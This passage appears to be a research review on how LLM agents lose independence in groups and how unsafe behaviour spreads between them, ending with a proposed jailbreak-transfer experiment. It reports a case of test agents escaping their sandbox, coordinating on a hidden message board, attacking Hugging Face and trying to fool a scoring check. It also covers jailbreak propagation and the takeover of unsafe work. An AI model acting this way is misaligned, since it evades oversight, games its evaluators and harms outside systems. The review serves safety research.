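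The experiment does suggest that some of the lost independence may be recoverable, perhaps by asking agents again in private. *What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching* (2026) compared the positions agents took in a debate with those they gave off the record. When the social setting encouraged agreement, the two differed more than 30% of the time for several models, and more than 80% of the time for Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4 and GLM-5. Without such pressure, they typically differed less than 10% of the time.

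### Whether agents voice their dissent

If agents often disagree in private, getting them to say so might prevent a false consensus. *Multi-Agent Discussion Gains Less When Dissent Is Withheld* (Mansuri, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a simple model to work out when this would help. In the model, every agent has a private answer and a public one, and each answer is either right or wrong.

Suppose that nearly all the agents are wrong. An agent with the right answer sees a wrong majority, and with probability c it withholds its dissent and states the majority's answer. If it does, it also adopts that answer privately with probability a. If it speaks up instead, the others may reconsider. Let γ be the net rate at which reconsidering moves agents towards the right answer. The correct minority then grows if the gains from open dissent exceed the losses from giving in:

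(1 − c)γ > ca

Solving for c gives the critical withholding rate:

c* = γ / (γ + a)

For example, if γ is 0.6 and a is 0.5, c* is about 0.55, so the team can recover as long as correct agents withhold their dissent less than about 55% of the time. If agents never adopt the answers they state under pressure, a is 0 and c* is 1, so withheld dissent alone can't keep the team in a wrong consensus.

Mansuri and colleagues estimated these rates for nine models on hidden-profile tasks, using teams made up of copies of a single model. In each round, they also asked the agents for an answer and told them nobody would see it. Agents withheld dissent less when told to answer honestly and more when told to value cohesion. The further a team's withholding rate exceeded its critical rate, the less the team gained from discussion compared with a vote on its first answers. The same pattern appeared on two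 further benchmarks but was unclear on MuSiQue, where reconsidering made agents' answers worse on balance.

A follow-up with four models tested whether withholding dissent was the cause. When the researchers made agents withhold all dissent, discussion produced almost no gain. But making them voice all their dissent helped only GPT-4o-mini, because the other three models already gave nearly the same answers in public and in private.

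Silent dissent can explain only part of the agreement between agents, and for models that reason before answering, it is not the main obstacle. These models voiced their dissent more often than the others, but they also tended to adopt the majority's answer in private. Turning their reasoning off made them adopt it less and raised the gain from discussion. The reasoning models also mostly shared evidence that supported their own answer, which left the team without facts it needed.

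The study measured the agents' accuracy but not how correlated their errors were. A team that recovers through open dissent still ends up agreeing, although on a better answer.

### Resistance to peers and its cost

A developer could also try to make agents harder to sway. In *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, Hussain and Nielbo (2026) tested this on 23 open-weight models. Each model answered a question alone, then again after reading that its peers unanimously preferred a different answer.

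When four peers agreed on a wrong answer, the models switched to it on 22.8% of the questions they had first answered correctly in MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. They switched on 54.8% in GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and on 71.0% in SimpleQA, which asks for short facts without offering options. Some of the original correct answers were lucky guesses. When the models had also kept their correct answer against a single wrong peer, they switched less often, on 14.7% of questions in MMLU and 34.4% in GPQA.

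Hussain and Nielbo measured two things for each method of reducing conformity. Resistance is the share of right answers that a model keeps when its peers are wrong, and receptivity is the share of wrong answers that it corrects when its peers are right. The table gives the changes on MMLU in percentage points. (The prompt called Reflection has nothing to do with the reflection control, in which agents revise alone.)

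| Method | Resistance | Receptivity |
|---|---|---|
| Devil's Advocate: a further peer disagrees with the majority, but is also wrong | +1.5 | −3.7 |
| Question Distillation | +5.1 | −5.8 |
| Empowered Persona | +4.5 | −9.5 |
| Anchored Reconsideration: change only for a reason the model can name | +4.9 | −10.7 |
| Reflection | +7.9 | −15.3 |
| Reasoning first, on subjects where answers can be worked out | +7.2 | +9.6 |
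| Reasoning first, on subjects that depend on recall | +0.9 | −1.3 |

The first five methods require an immediate answer, and all of them increase resistance but reduce receptivity. The model has only its own answer and its peers' claim to go on, so it cannot tell a wrong claim from a right one. When its peers unanimously disagree with it, reflection helps overall only if the model is right at least about twice as often as they are (15.3/7.9 ≈ 1.9).

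A model that fully resisted its peers' influence would repeat its first-pass answers whatever they said. First-pass tests would then predict its behaviour exactly, but the model would also keep every mistake its peers could have corrected. Developers can protect independence this way, but they give up much of the benefit of letting agents talk.

Reasoning avoided the trade-off only on subjects such as mathematics, where a model can check an answer without relying on its peers. On GPQA and SimpleQA, it raised resistance by 4.7 and 5.9 points but lowered receptivity by 10.0 and 7.3. Some caution is needed because Hussain and Nielbo divided the MMLU subjects into two groups after seeing the overall pattern, though an independent rater using their written criterion agreed on 56 of the 57 subjects. Their result is compatible with the finding that reasoning makes discussion less useful, because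 in a hidden-profile task the deciding facts are in other agents' contexts and an agent can't reach the right answer by reasoning alone.

(Peers don't always pull a model towards their answer. *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models* (2026) also measured how strongly peers "backfire", and some pushed other models away from their position. That would make agents disagree more, but it would only reduce joint failure if the peer was wrong.)

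### Predicting a group from single agents

In *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, Baumann and Starnini (2026) tried to predict a group's behavior from tests of individual agents. They studied networks of 1,000 agents in which each agent saw a political post, and how many of the accounts it followed had already shared it, before deciding whether to share it too. All the agents ran the same small model from Mistral.

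The researchers first measured f(m, k), the probability that a single agent shares the post when m of its k contacts have done so. They asked the model 200 times for each combination. An agent that declines gets another chance whenever more of its contacts share, so the probability that it has shared by the time m contacts have done so is

F(m, k) = 1 − [1 − f(1, k)] × [1 − f(2, k)] × … × [1 − f(m, k)]

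If f is 10%, 20% and 30% for one, two and three sharing contacts, the agent has a 49.6% chance of sharing by the third (1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7). Baumann and Starnini used these probabilities and the structure of the network to calculate how far a post would spread. Their results, including the number of initial sharers needed to set off a large cascade, closely matched full simulations in which the model made every decision.

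The forecasts matched the results only when the single-agent tests reproduced the agent's social situation. An agent almost never shared a post when 2 of its 10 contacts had shared it, but when 20 of 100 had, it shared with a probability of 20% to 94%, depending on the post. Forecasts based only on the fraction of contacts who had shared a post were therefore often wrong. On the network where agents differed most in their number of contacts, their predictions of the final share of agents reached were off by 17 to 38 percentage points on average.

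This helps to explain why the agents' separate choices in Hashemi and colleagues' music experiment could not predict which songs would win. Those agents chose songs without seeing the popularity counts, whereas Baumann and Starnini gave isolated agents the counts they would see in the group.

The success is less surprising given that the agents had no memory and saw only the post and two numbers. Measuring even this simple response took about two million queries per post. A working agent's context may contain months of notes and messages, and no one could test every version of it.

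### Who reads whom

A group's arrangement determines what ends up in each agent's context. The most direct way to keep agents apart is to keep their proposals separate until the best one is selected. Ann and colleagues found that this worked better than interactive refinement on two optimisation tasks. Developers can also let agents talk but control whose messages each one reads.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Social Networks of LLM Agents*, studied how the choice of messages affects a group. In their system, each source gets a score that combines how much an agent has heard from it with how prominent it is in the network. A setting called attention width, β, turns the scores into shares of the agent's attention:

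share of source j = (score of j)^(1/β) / sum of (score)^(1/β) over all sources

If three sources score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the top source gets about 91% of the attention at a width of 0.3, but only 43% at a width of 3. The software then shows the agent messages from the sources with the largest shares, including enough sources to cover 90% of its attention. Attention width therefore depends partly on how the agent is deployed, not only on the model.

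The theory measures a group by its effective sample size, the number of equally weighted starting opinions that would produce an equally accurate average. When attention is narrow enough and one agent dominates, this number is at most 8, however large the group. When attention is very wide and links run both ways, it approaches

(sum of the agents' numbers of links)² / sum of the squares of those numbers

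For a ring of 24 agents, where each has two links, the formula gives 24. If one agent is linked to the other 23, and they have no other links, it gives about 3.8 (46²/552). Wide attention therefore pools everyone's knowledge only if all the agents have the same number of links.

The experiments mostly used copies of one small Qwen model. On hidden-profile problems, 24 agents each had a different clue, and the researchers placed a confident but mistaken agent at the centre of the network. Widening attention raised the group's accuracy by 64 percentage points on these problems and by 61 points in Werewolf, a game in which players try to identify a hidden opponent. The researchers also tested a rule that lowers the weight of any source that gets too much attention. With narrow attention, applying this rule once per round raised accuracy from 10% to 61% on the hidden-profile problems, but only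 from 5% to 18% in Werewolf.

These results show that agents can communicate without herding, even when they are copies of one model. They don't show that the agents stay independent, because pooling works by letting each agent's information influence the others. The theory also assumes that the agents' starting errors are independent. If several models learned the same mistake in training, a balanced network will spread the agents' attention evenly across copies of that mistake.

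The network study and the cascade study support testing agents one at a time, as long as the contexts are realistic. Two agents normally generate their answers separately once their contexts are fixed, so any link between their failures comes from similarities in their weights or contexts. (Shared random seeds, like those in Ali's experiments, are an exception.) A tester who has both agents' real contexts can therefore question each agent alone and still detect any such link.

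But the two contexts have to come from the same point in the same run. If both agents read a wrong document on Monday and a correct one on Tuesday, a tester who pairs A's Monday context with B's Tuesday context will miss the joint failures that the wrong document caused, even though both contexts are real. The agents also have to work together to produce these contexts, so testing them separately can replace a joint test but not the earlier interaction.

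## Whether unsafe behaviour spreads between models as wrong answers do

Most experiments on how models lose independence score agents on mathematics, factual questions or research ideas. Safety failures might spread less easily than wrong answers on these tasks. Developers train models to recognise and refuse harmful requests, so one agent's objection could stop the rest, whereas an agent that gets a chemistry question wrong often can't tell. But safety failures could also overlap more easily, because two models can both fail on a jailbreak without giving the same answer.

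The few safety results from debate experiments are mixed. Batra and colleagues found that debate had little effect on Qwen's agreement about harmful requests, but Geng and colleagues found that GPT-5 often changed its position on moral dilemmas and safety queries.

### Three ways for two agents to fail together

Suppose one agent reads a company's incoming email and another, running a different model, makes the company's payments. An attacker could get both to behave unsafely in three ways.

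In jailbreak transfer, the attacker's message reaches both agents and works on each of them separately. The agents need not have communicated at all.

In propagation, the message works only on the email agent, which then writes an unsafe instruction that the payment agent follows. The payment agent might well have refused the original message.

Agents can also converge before the attack, over a longer period. Two agents work together for weeks on harmless tasks and come to share assumptions, for instance that urgent requests from the finance director need no second check. When an attack comes, both fail, although only one would have failed in a fresh context.

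A filter on messages between agents may stop propagation, but it won't stop a jailbreak that reaches both agents directly. It will probably also miss convergence, because none of the messages that cause it is harmful on its own.

Two agents can fail together even when jailbreaks don't transfer between them, because one can pass unsafe output to the other. Suppose an email agent and a payment agent each fail on 5% of attacks when tested alone, and the failures are independent, so both fail on 0.25%. Now suppose every unsafe output from the email agent reaches the payment agent, which acts on 60% of them. Both then fail on 3% of the attacks aimed at the email agent, twelve times the earlier rate. Testing the agents separately would still show independent failures.

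### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks escaped their isolated test environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Nobody had jailbroken the agents. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone on a task from ExploitGym, a benchmark in which a model must exploit a particular software flaw. The most detailed account of their behaviour is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research based it on the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning.

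Roughly 1,200 agents found an unauthorised way to leave messages for one another, and about 700 of them joined an attack. Of the 533 agents that had been on this message board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% took part. Participation was about 20% until one agent reported a breakthrough, then rose rapidly.

Some agents gave their peers' behaviour as a reason. One acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." But this was not the most common reason. METR had AI agents label the motives of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, with several motives allowed for each. The labelling agents judged that 97 were looking for information about the program that would score them, 25 were following an assignment or division of labour, and 21 wanted to help their peers or the group. Peers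 may also have influenced agents that never mentioned them, since agents got both the plan and the means from the message board.

Peer influence is easier to see where agents acted against their own interests. Some ran experiments for the group that were likely to ruin their own tasks, and other agents pressed them to do it. One tried to put off such an experiment for two hours, but decided to go ahead after a peer urged it to keep its promise and argued that the results would help hundreds of others. The agents' shared goal of passing can't easily explain that choice, although the agent had reason to think its own chances of passing were already poor.

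Refusals were rare. METR describes one agent that recognised the activity as malicious and decided to stay out of it entirely. Another avoided deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines but continued the attack in other ways. According to ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident*, OpenAI said some agents refused to take part because they considered the attack unethical. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none tried to.

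Restraint could spread between agents too. One agent asked the others for consent to email the owner of a private dataset and request access. Another objected that this would be social engineering, which means manipulating a person to get access, and the first agent dropped the idea.

### Why the incident cannot isolate peer influence

*Interactive Alignment* (2026) considers the incident a strong case of ideas spreading from agent to agent. In one example, an early agent's notes to a successor included the mistaken belief that the scoring program would check how each agent had obtained its answer. The successor accepted this, and agents spent days trying to fool the supposed check. OpenAI had never switched on such a check, so the agents could have submitted the answers they already had. But agents also read the published paper on ExploitGym and could have got the same idea from it, so the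 belief may have had a common cause as well as spreading from agent to agent.

The agents were also closely related. About 95% of those involved ran a single unreleased research model, and most of the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model. Agents this similar can make the same choice without any contact. For instance, two agents set up personal mailboxes on the message board about five hours apart, and METR thinks the second came up with the idea independently. Later, another agent looked at an existing mailbox and copied it. METR could tell copying from separate invention only by reading the agents' written reasoning.

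Training may have given the agents the same tendency to cooperate. OpenAI's technical report on the incident says its models learn to work with other agents through an official tool. In rare cases during training, they also improvised their own channels, and training reinforced this behaviour. An agent that takes instructions from a stranger on a message board may therefore be following a tendency it learned in training, before it read any of the messages.

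The tasks also pushed agents toward cheating. Of the benchmark's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and some of these may be impossible. These 198 make up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Anderson adds in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. The 90% participation rate therefore comes mostly from agents that had begun to misbehave before they met their peers, and it is weak evidence of how a well-behaved agent would respond to the same messages.

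OpenAI had also weakened the models' safeguards to measure their full abilities, and its first announcement says that all the models involved had reduced refusals for cybersecurity requests. After the incident, the company found that running models with the instructions and software of its commercial products could make them over 100 times less likely to attack outside systems during ExploitGym tests. The low number of refusals in July may therefore be due as much to how the models were set up as to the agents' influence on one another.

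To isolate peer influence, investigators would have to run the same models on the same tasks with and without the message board. METR could not do this because OpenAI had withdrawn the main model from use. METR also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the incident, to read the transcripts, and found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. The counts of motives and refusals are therefore rough.

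Even if the agents strongly influenced each other, nearly all of that influence was between copies of one model. The incident shows that agents can act unsafely together on a large scale without an outside attacker, but it doesn't show that unsafe behaviour spreads easily from one company's model to another's.

### Continuing another agent's unsafe work

An agent that would never start an unsafe plan may still continue one that another agent started. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) compares this to an epidemic, in which a rare first case can lead to many others. If each of 1,000 agents has a 0.1% chance of starting an unsafe plan, the chance that at least one does is about 63%. How far the plan then spreads depends on how many agents receive it, how many of those adopt it, and how quickly they correct themselves.

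Wu and colleagues tested how readily agents adopt such a plan. They built 20 scenarios in which an agent uses software tools and a protected log records any prohibited action. In one condition, the agent had an ordinary task. In another, it was told to continue unfinished work in its context that was already heading towards a prohibited action. A modified Qwen model had written this work.

Across four model set-ups, agents took prohibited actions in 0% to 5% of ordinary tasks and in 40% to 95% of cases with the inserted work. They took these actions 5 to 45 percentage points more often with the inserted work than when asked directly for the same harmful action. A developer who tests agents only with harmful requests could therefore underestimate how often they take prohibited actions when they take over another agent's work.

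These rates may not apply to messages from peers. The inserted work appeared as part of the agent's own history, and Batra and colleagues found that the same text influences an agent more when the agent thinks it wrote the text itself. Wu and colleagues also chose the unsafe work themselves and tested only one handover at a time, so they did not observe whether an unsafe plan would pass through a chain of agents.

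(Agents can also be in contact when their developers think they aren't. In the same study, two supposedly separate runs could exchange data under the default settings of a public testing tool.)

### Drift during competitive games

In *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits*, Chang, Luss and colleagues (2026) looked for a more gradual change. Three agents played five rounds of a game in which they could cooperate or exploit each other, with a short conversation before each decision. The researchers gave one player the same yes-or-no questionnaire before and after the game, covering traits such as agreeableness and willingness to manipulate people.

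This player was always told to compete, but its instructions were otherwise neutral. In some games, the other two players had the same instructions. In other games, one of them was told to value cooperation and honesty, and the other was told to win by any means, including deception. The table shows how much the neutral player's agreement with Machiavellian statements changed, in percentage points.

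| Model | All players neutral | One cooperative and one malicious player |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | +6 | +36 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | +14 | +25 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0 | +1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | −9 | −8 |

Llama's 6-point increase was too small to be statistically significant, but the jump to 36 suggests that a malicious player can have a large effect. DeepSeek changed a lot even without a malicious player, perhaps because competition alone encourages Machiavellian attitudes. gpt-oss-120b hardly changed, and Qwen became less Machiavellian in both settings.

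The same kind of interaction thus moved different models in different directions, which makes it harder to predict whether models will converge. A few games between Llama and Qwen could bring their attitudes closer together or push them further apart, depending on where each started. The two settings also differed only in the players' instructions, while the mix of models stayed the same. A model that agrees with more Machiavellian statements isn't necessarily easier to jailbreak, either.

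Chang and colleagues also tried to prevent the drift. Repeating a player's original instructions before every turn made it worse, and Llama's change rose to 45 points. When they instead added statements of traits the model had shown before the game, such as treating others with kindness, the change was only 4 points. These statements came from the same collection as the test questions, so part of the improvement may come from models repeating what they had just read. Still, the result suggests that developers can counteract some drift without retraining the model.

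### Ideas that pass themselves on

Some messages encourage the agents that read them to pass them on. *Mind Viruses* (2026) calls these mind viruses and describes how oddly models write after reading them. Infected models write about resonance and frequencies, describe themselves as carriers of memory, or predict a great convergence. Most of this has little to do with the idea of spreading the message. The themes came directly from the researchers' starting messages, so agents would not necessarily come up with them by themselves.

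Anderson reports that Papadopoulos and co-authors (2026) studied how misaligned ideas spread between agents and found the risks currently easy to mitigate. Anderson suggests that this finding may partly reflect how hard it is to imitate realistic spread in a laboratory. An idea that has survived for weeks in a large group of agents might be more persuasive than one researchers made up for an experiment.

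Weckbecker and co-authors (2026) studied a less visible kind of spread, building on subliminal learning, in which one model picks up a trait from another through training data that never mentions the trait. Chang and colleagues report that Weckbecker's team found a similar effect without training, in which a prompt with hidden associations can spread a bias through a group of agents. Anderson points out that such associations would be much harder to filter out than openly harmful messages. If they also carry over between different models, two agents could develop the same weakness through conversations that look harmless.

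### Influence within and between models

Spread between different models threatens model diversity, and one small study seems to show that it is stronger than spread between copies of the same model. In *Contagion Networks* (Liu, 2026), each of three agents chooses among several ways of reasoning, such as working step by step. In each round, an agent writes two answers using different strategies, and another agent picks the better one. Software then makes the winning strategy 8% more likely and the losing one 4% less likely, before rescaling the probabilities, so an agent can come to favour the strategies its evaluator prefers.

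Liu measures how far agent A's verdicts move agent B's mix of strategies, as a fraction γ of its original size. The fractions for all pairs go into a table, with 1s on the diagonal for each agent's influence on itself. The table's largest eigenvalue measures how much the group amplifies a preference as it passes round repeatedly. If each of three agents moves both of the others by the same fraction, the result is

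amplification = 1 + 2γ

so a value of 1.3 corresponds to γ = 0.15.

When agents that all ran DeepSeek were all linked to one another, the amplification was 1.402, higher than the average of 1.296 over four runs in a group made up of GPT-4o, DeepSeek and Claude. In a one-way chain of DeepSeek agents, it was only 1.002. The gap between the chain and the mixed group is almost no evidence about model diversity, because influence in a one-way chain never returns to the agent that started it, so the amplification is 1 however strongly each agent affects the next.

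If anything, preferences spread slightly less between different models than between copies of the same model. This is consistent with model diversity offering some protection, but the samples are too small to establish it. The measure also records the size of a change but not its direction, and the software changes an agent's strategies after every verdict, even a random one. Some apparent contagion would therefore appear whether or not agents were adopting each other's preferences. A preference for step-by-step reasoning is also very different from a safety failure.

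### Debates that made answers safer

Conversation between different models can also reduce unsafe behaviour. *RedDebate* (Asad, Obadinma and colleagues, 2025) gave harmful requests to two groups of three models, which discussed their answers for three rounds. One group had small Mistral, Llama and Phi models, and the other had Gemma, Qwen and a Llama model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. A separate model judged whether each answer was safe.

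The table shows the percentage of unsafe answers to requests from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful prompts.

| Way of answering | Mistral, Llama and Phi | Gemma, Qwen and R1-Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Alone, once | 38.7 | 44.4 |
| Alone, with revisions | 32.9 | 37.0 |
| Debate among peers | 28.8 | 34.7 |
| Debate with one supporter and one critic | 24.9 | 36.4 |
| Debate with a questioner | 21.0 | 28.9 |

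The second row is a reflection control, which accounts for more than half of the improvement between answering once and debating with peers. Talking with peers lowered the rate by a further 4.1 percentage points in one group and 2.3 in the other. These figures probably understate debate's effect by the final round, because they average over all three rounds, including the opening answers.

Safety improved more when another agent, GPT-4o-mini, asked the others to justify their answers and pointed out gaps. A weaker model in the same role also improved safety, so the gain does not depend on GPT-4o-mini's own safety training.

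The benefit varied by model, and debate can correct one model's unsafe answers while causing another model in the same group to give them. Mistral, the least safe model, gave unsafe answers 58.5% of the time alone, 48.5% after revising alone and 37.2% in peer debate. Llama's rate fell from 21.9% to 19.1% when it revised alone, but only to 21.3% in debate. Llama and Phi sometimes gave a short, cautious answer at first, then an unsafe one after responding to the other models.

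In a further test, Asad and colleagues found that models from the GPT-OSS family avoided unsafe answers but rarely engaged with their peers on harmful requests. One model from that family, gpt-oss-120b, also hardly changed during the competitive games. How much agents influence each other's safety may therefore depend heavily on how developers trained them. Debate also improved safety from round to round in a group of larger models, Grok 4, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer models have since replaced all three.

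### Whether the debates reduced joint failure

A lower rate of unsafe answers does not imply that agents fail together less often. RedDebate's two main measures are the share of unsafe answers and how often an agent moves from an unsafe answer to a safe one. Asad and colleagues calculate both for each agent or over all agents together, so neither shows whether two agents failed on the same request.

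The published rates allow a rough estimate of how often Mistral and Llama both fail on the same request, if the averages over rounds are treated as rates for a single answer. If their failures were independent, both would fail on 12.8% of requests when answering alone (0.585 × 0.219) and 7.9% in peer debate. But if Llama's failures in debate all fell on requests that Mistral also failed, both would fail on 21.3%. The same average rates are therefore consistent with debate having made joint failure much rarer or considerably more common.

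The correlation may be higher, because each agent saw all the others' answers from earlier rounds. Asad and colleagues warn that agents with the same flawed belief may be unable to correct one another, so they keep the safety judge out of the debate.

RedDebate also comes close to testing how earlier interaction affects later attacks. In some versions, a model wrote down lessons from unsafe answers, and the agents could use these lessons in later debates. With the questioner present, written lessons reduced unsafe answers from 21.0% to 15.2% in one group and from 28.9% to 6.4% in the other. When software turned the lessons into rules that blocked similar requests before they reached a model, the rates fell to 3.6% and 0.2%.

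These agents carried lessons from one interaction into the next, and these made them safer. But they had been discussing harmful requests, so the result doesn't show how weeks of ordinary work would affect their safety. Shared lessons are also a common cause of failure. If they don't cover a new kind of attack, they fail for every agent at once, and any protection then depends on the remaining differences between the models.

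### Direct evidence on jailbreak transfer

None of these experiments directly tests whether interaction changes jailbreak transfer. Researchers would have to compare how often the same jailbreaks work on both of two different models before and after the models interact. Angell and colleagues measured transfer, but only between models in fresh contexts. RedDebate used different models and real harmful requests, but the models discussed the requests while answering them, so a change could have come from propagation or from advice in the discussion. The competitive-game experiments measured attitudes before and after interaction, not whether jailbreaks worked. Wu and colleagues measured harmful actions, but they inserted the unsafe work instead of letting it develop through interaction.

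The results do not show whether ordinary interaction would raise or lower the transfer of unsafe behaviour between models. Inheriting unsafe work makes agents much more likely to cause harm, while being questioned by peers makes them less likely to. Interaction could raise transfer by giving both models the same unsafe assumptions, or lower it by giving one of them a new reason to refuse.

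## How to test jailbreak transfer before and after agents interact

No published study appears to have tested two different models separately on the same jailbreaks before and after the models interacted. Batra and colleagues came closest, since a third of their 2,400 questions were about safety and refusal, and they compared debate with a reflection control. But their agents debated the same questions they were tested on, and every team consisted of copies of one model. The experiment proposed below combines parts of existing studies.

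### Teams and histories

The experiment varies each agent's history, which is everything that enters its context before the attack. The models, the type of work and the attack items stay the same.

1. Pick two models, A and B, and form three kinds of two-agent team: A with A, B with B, and A with B.
2. For each kind, set up groups of five teams with the same type of task, tools and instructions. Within each group, assign the five histories below at random.
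3. When the teams have finished, save a copy of each agent's whole context, including its notes and stored memory.
4. Give each copy one sealed attack item, record its reply and actions, and delete the copy.
5. Return to the saved context for the next item, and for every repeat of the same item.

| History | What the two agents do | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh | Nothing before the attack | – |
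| Solo work | Each works alone on different documents | A long working context |
| Shared documents | Each works alone on the same documents | Common material |
| Transcript | Each reads those documents and another team's conversation about them | Text written by peers |
| Conversation | They discuss the documents with each other | Live exchange |

Both agents in a team receive the same items, but neither sees the other's reply, so one agent's failure cannot cause the other's. Each reply should also have its own random seed, because shared seeds can link answers, as Ali's experiments showed.

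Each copy of an agent gets only one attack item because earlier attacks can affect its later replies. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026), models that had refused a harmful request became much more likely to comply when a hostile user kept the conversation going.

The experiment needs both A–A and B–B teams. If B is easier to jailbreak than A, comparing mixed teams with A–A teams alone would confuse B's weakness with an effect of mixing models. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, deliberately varied the models in this way over 18,000 tasks that one agent handed to another. When both agents ran the same Mistral model, both failed on 90.0% of the tasks on which at least one did. Some of those failures may have passed from the first agent to the second with the work. Using a different model for the second agent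 weakened the link between their failures, but choosing that model from a different company did not weaken it further. Researchers with a small budget should therefore vary the model before worrying about the vendor.

Bhardwaj and colleagues also included a same-model pair that they left unchanged in every condition. It showed no significant difference in any of 15 comparisons, which suggests that nothing else had shifted between conditions. A jailbreak transfer test can include a similar control by keeping one pair of agents in fresh contexts and giving them the same items in every batch. If their failure rate changes, the provider may have updated a model during the experiment.

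### What each comparison isolates

Each history in the table adds one ingredient to the previous row, so researchers can estimate that ingredient's effect by comparing the two rows. Comparing conversation with a fresh context would be misleading, because ordinary work can change how safely an agent behaves even if it never meets another agent.

In *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents*, Sun, Liu and Weng (2026) gave seven open-weight models between 0 and 20 ordinary tasks with software tools, then a harmful request. All seven were safer after doing the tasks. Llama-3.1-8B behaved safely on 5.7% of the harmful requests with no prior tasks, 38.8% after one task and 57.8% after twenty. The largest Gemma model went from 82.9% to 91.8%. Without a control group of models that work alone, researchers could easily mistake this improvement for an effect of conversation.

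The content of the context matters as well as its length. After twenty real tasks, Llama-3.3-70B's safety rate rose from 24% to 62%. The rate reached only 26% when Sun and colleagues kept the model's own responses but replaced the requests with random text, and 86% when they kept the requests but replaced the responses with agreeable filler. Other models reacted differently, and random requests raised one Qwen model's safety rate more than real ones did. So agents in the solo condition should do real work of the same kind as agents in the conversation condition, with a similar number of turns and amount of text.

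A longer context can also move two models' refusal rates in opposite directions. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) added up to 200,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) of padding to harmful tasks. GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to about 40%, while Grok 4 Fast's fell from about 80% to about 10%. Both models are now old, but a pair like this could fail together more or less often after long solo work, even if the agents never interacted.

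To isolate the effect of sharing material, researchers should draw the documents for the solo and shared conditions from the same pool. Each document then appears about equally often in both conditions, and only the sharing differs. If sharing matters, agents should fail together more often even if each agent's own failure rate stays the same, as Zinner found when eight endpoints received the same error.

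The transcript condition adds text written by peers but gives the agents no chance to reply. Each transcript should go to only one team. If twenty teams read the same one, a single odd remark could affect them all, and they would no longer be twenty separate tests. The transcript should also keep the speakers' labels. In experiments by Batra and colleagues, relabelling a peer's answer as the agent's own shifted the agent's preference at least 39 times as much as moving the answer elsewhere in the prompt.

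In a live conversation, an agent writes part of the text itself and its partner responds to what it wrote, and both could affect the results. *BLINDSPOT* (2026), a benchmark of long tasks with tools, compared a hostile user that adapts to the agent's replies with one that never sees them. Adapting raised the rate of unsafe behaviour from 11% to 22% in GPT-4o and from 1% to 4% in Claude Opus 4.6. In the transfer test, the partner discusses ordinary work and isn't trying to cause a failure, so live exchange may have a much smaller effect.

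### What the four views predict

The table gives each view's prediction of how much more often both agents in a mixed team fail on the same item than their separate failure rates would imply.

| View | Fresh | Solo work | Shared documents | Transcript | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence belongs to the models | Depends on the pair of models | Same as fresh | Same as fresh | Same as fresh | Same as fresh |
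| Conversation erodes independence | Baseline | Near baseline | Near baseline | Higher | Highest |
| Common causes matter more | Already substantial | Near fresh | Clearly higher | At least as high as with shared documents | Little higher than transcript |
| Deployment can keep agents apart | Highest, since the contexts are identical | Lowest | Between the two | Between the two | Above solo work, but no higher than fresh |

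The two views differ most clearly on the effects of shared documents and conversation. If the overlap jumps when the agents read the same documents and then stays level, common causes are the better explanation. If the overlap barely changes until the agents talk, conversation is the better explanation. The transcript condition separates the views less well because a transcript that both agents read is also shared material. Researchers could add a version that presents the transcript's arguments as an ordinary report without speakers. Any difference between the versions would come from the agents knowing that the text came from peers.

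Comparing same-model teams with mixed teams shows whether interaction removes the benefit of mixing models. If independence is a property of the models themselves, same-model teams should have more overlap than mixed teams, and the gap should be about the same in every condition. If conversation destroys model diversity, the gap should shrink as overlap in the mixed teams rises. The gap could also shrink somewhat because same-model teams start near the maximum overlap and have little room to rise, so the change in the mixed teams' overlap matters more than the gap.

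The experiment cannot measure how much joint failure comes from difficult items, because every condition uses the same items and their effect is already present in fresh contexts. More than one of the four views could also be correct. Shared documents and conversation might each add to joint failure, and the useful result would then be the size of each effect.

### Why observation alone cannot separate peer influence from common exposure

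Counting how often deployed agents fail together can't show whether they influenced each other, although it would be cheaper than testing them before and after they interact. The economist Charles Manski explained why using groups of people, who often behave alike either because each responds to how the others behave or because they have similar traits and face the same environment. He calls the difficulty of telling these explanations apart the reflection problem. In *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences and Life*, Manski (2006) compares it to watching a person and their mirror image move together. Someone who knew nothing about optics could not tell from the movements whether the image causes the person's movements, the person causes the image's, or something else causes both.

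A small model shows how the problem arises with two agents. Suppose that some teams work from a project note with a careless rule, for instance that urgent requests need no second check. Let γ be the direct effect of reading the note on an agent's failure rate, and let β be the fraction of its partner's increase that the agent picks up through conversation. With z equal to 1 for an agent that read the note and 0 for one that did not, the increases in the two failure rates are

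y_A = γz_A + βy_B

y_B = γz_B + βy_A

If both agents always read the note, both increases are the same, and solving the equations gives

y = γ / (1 − β)

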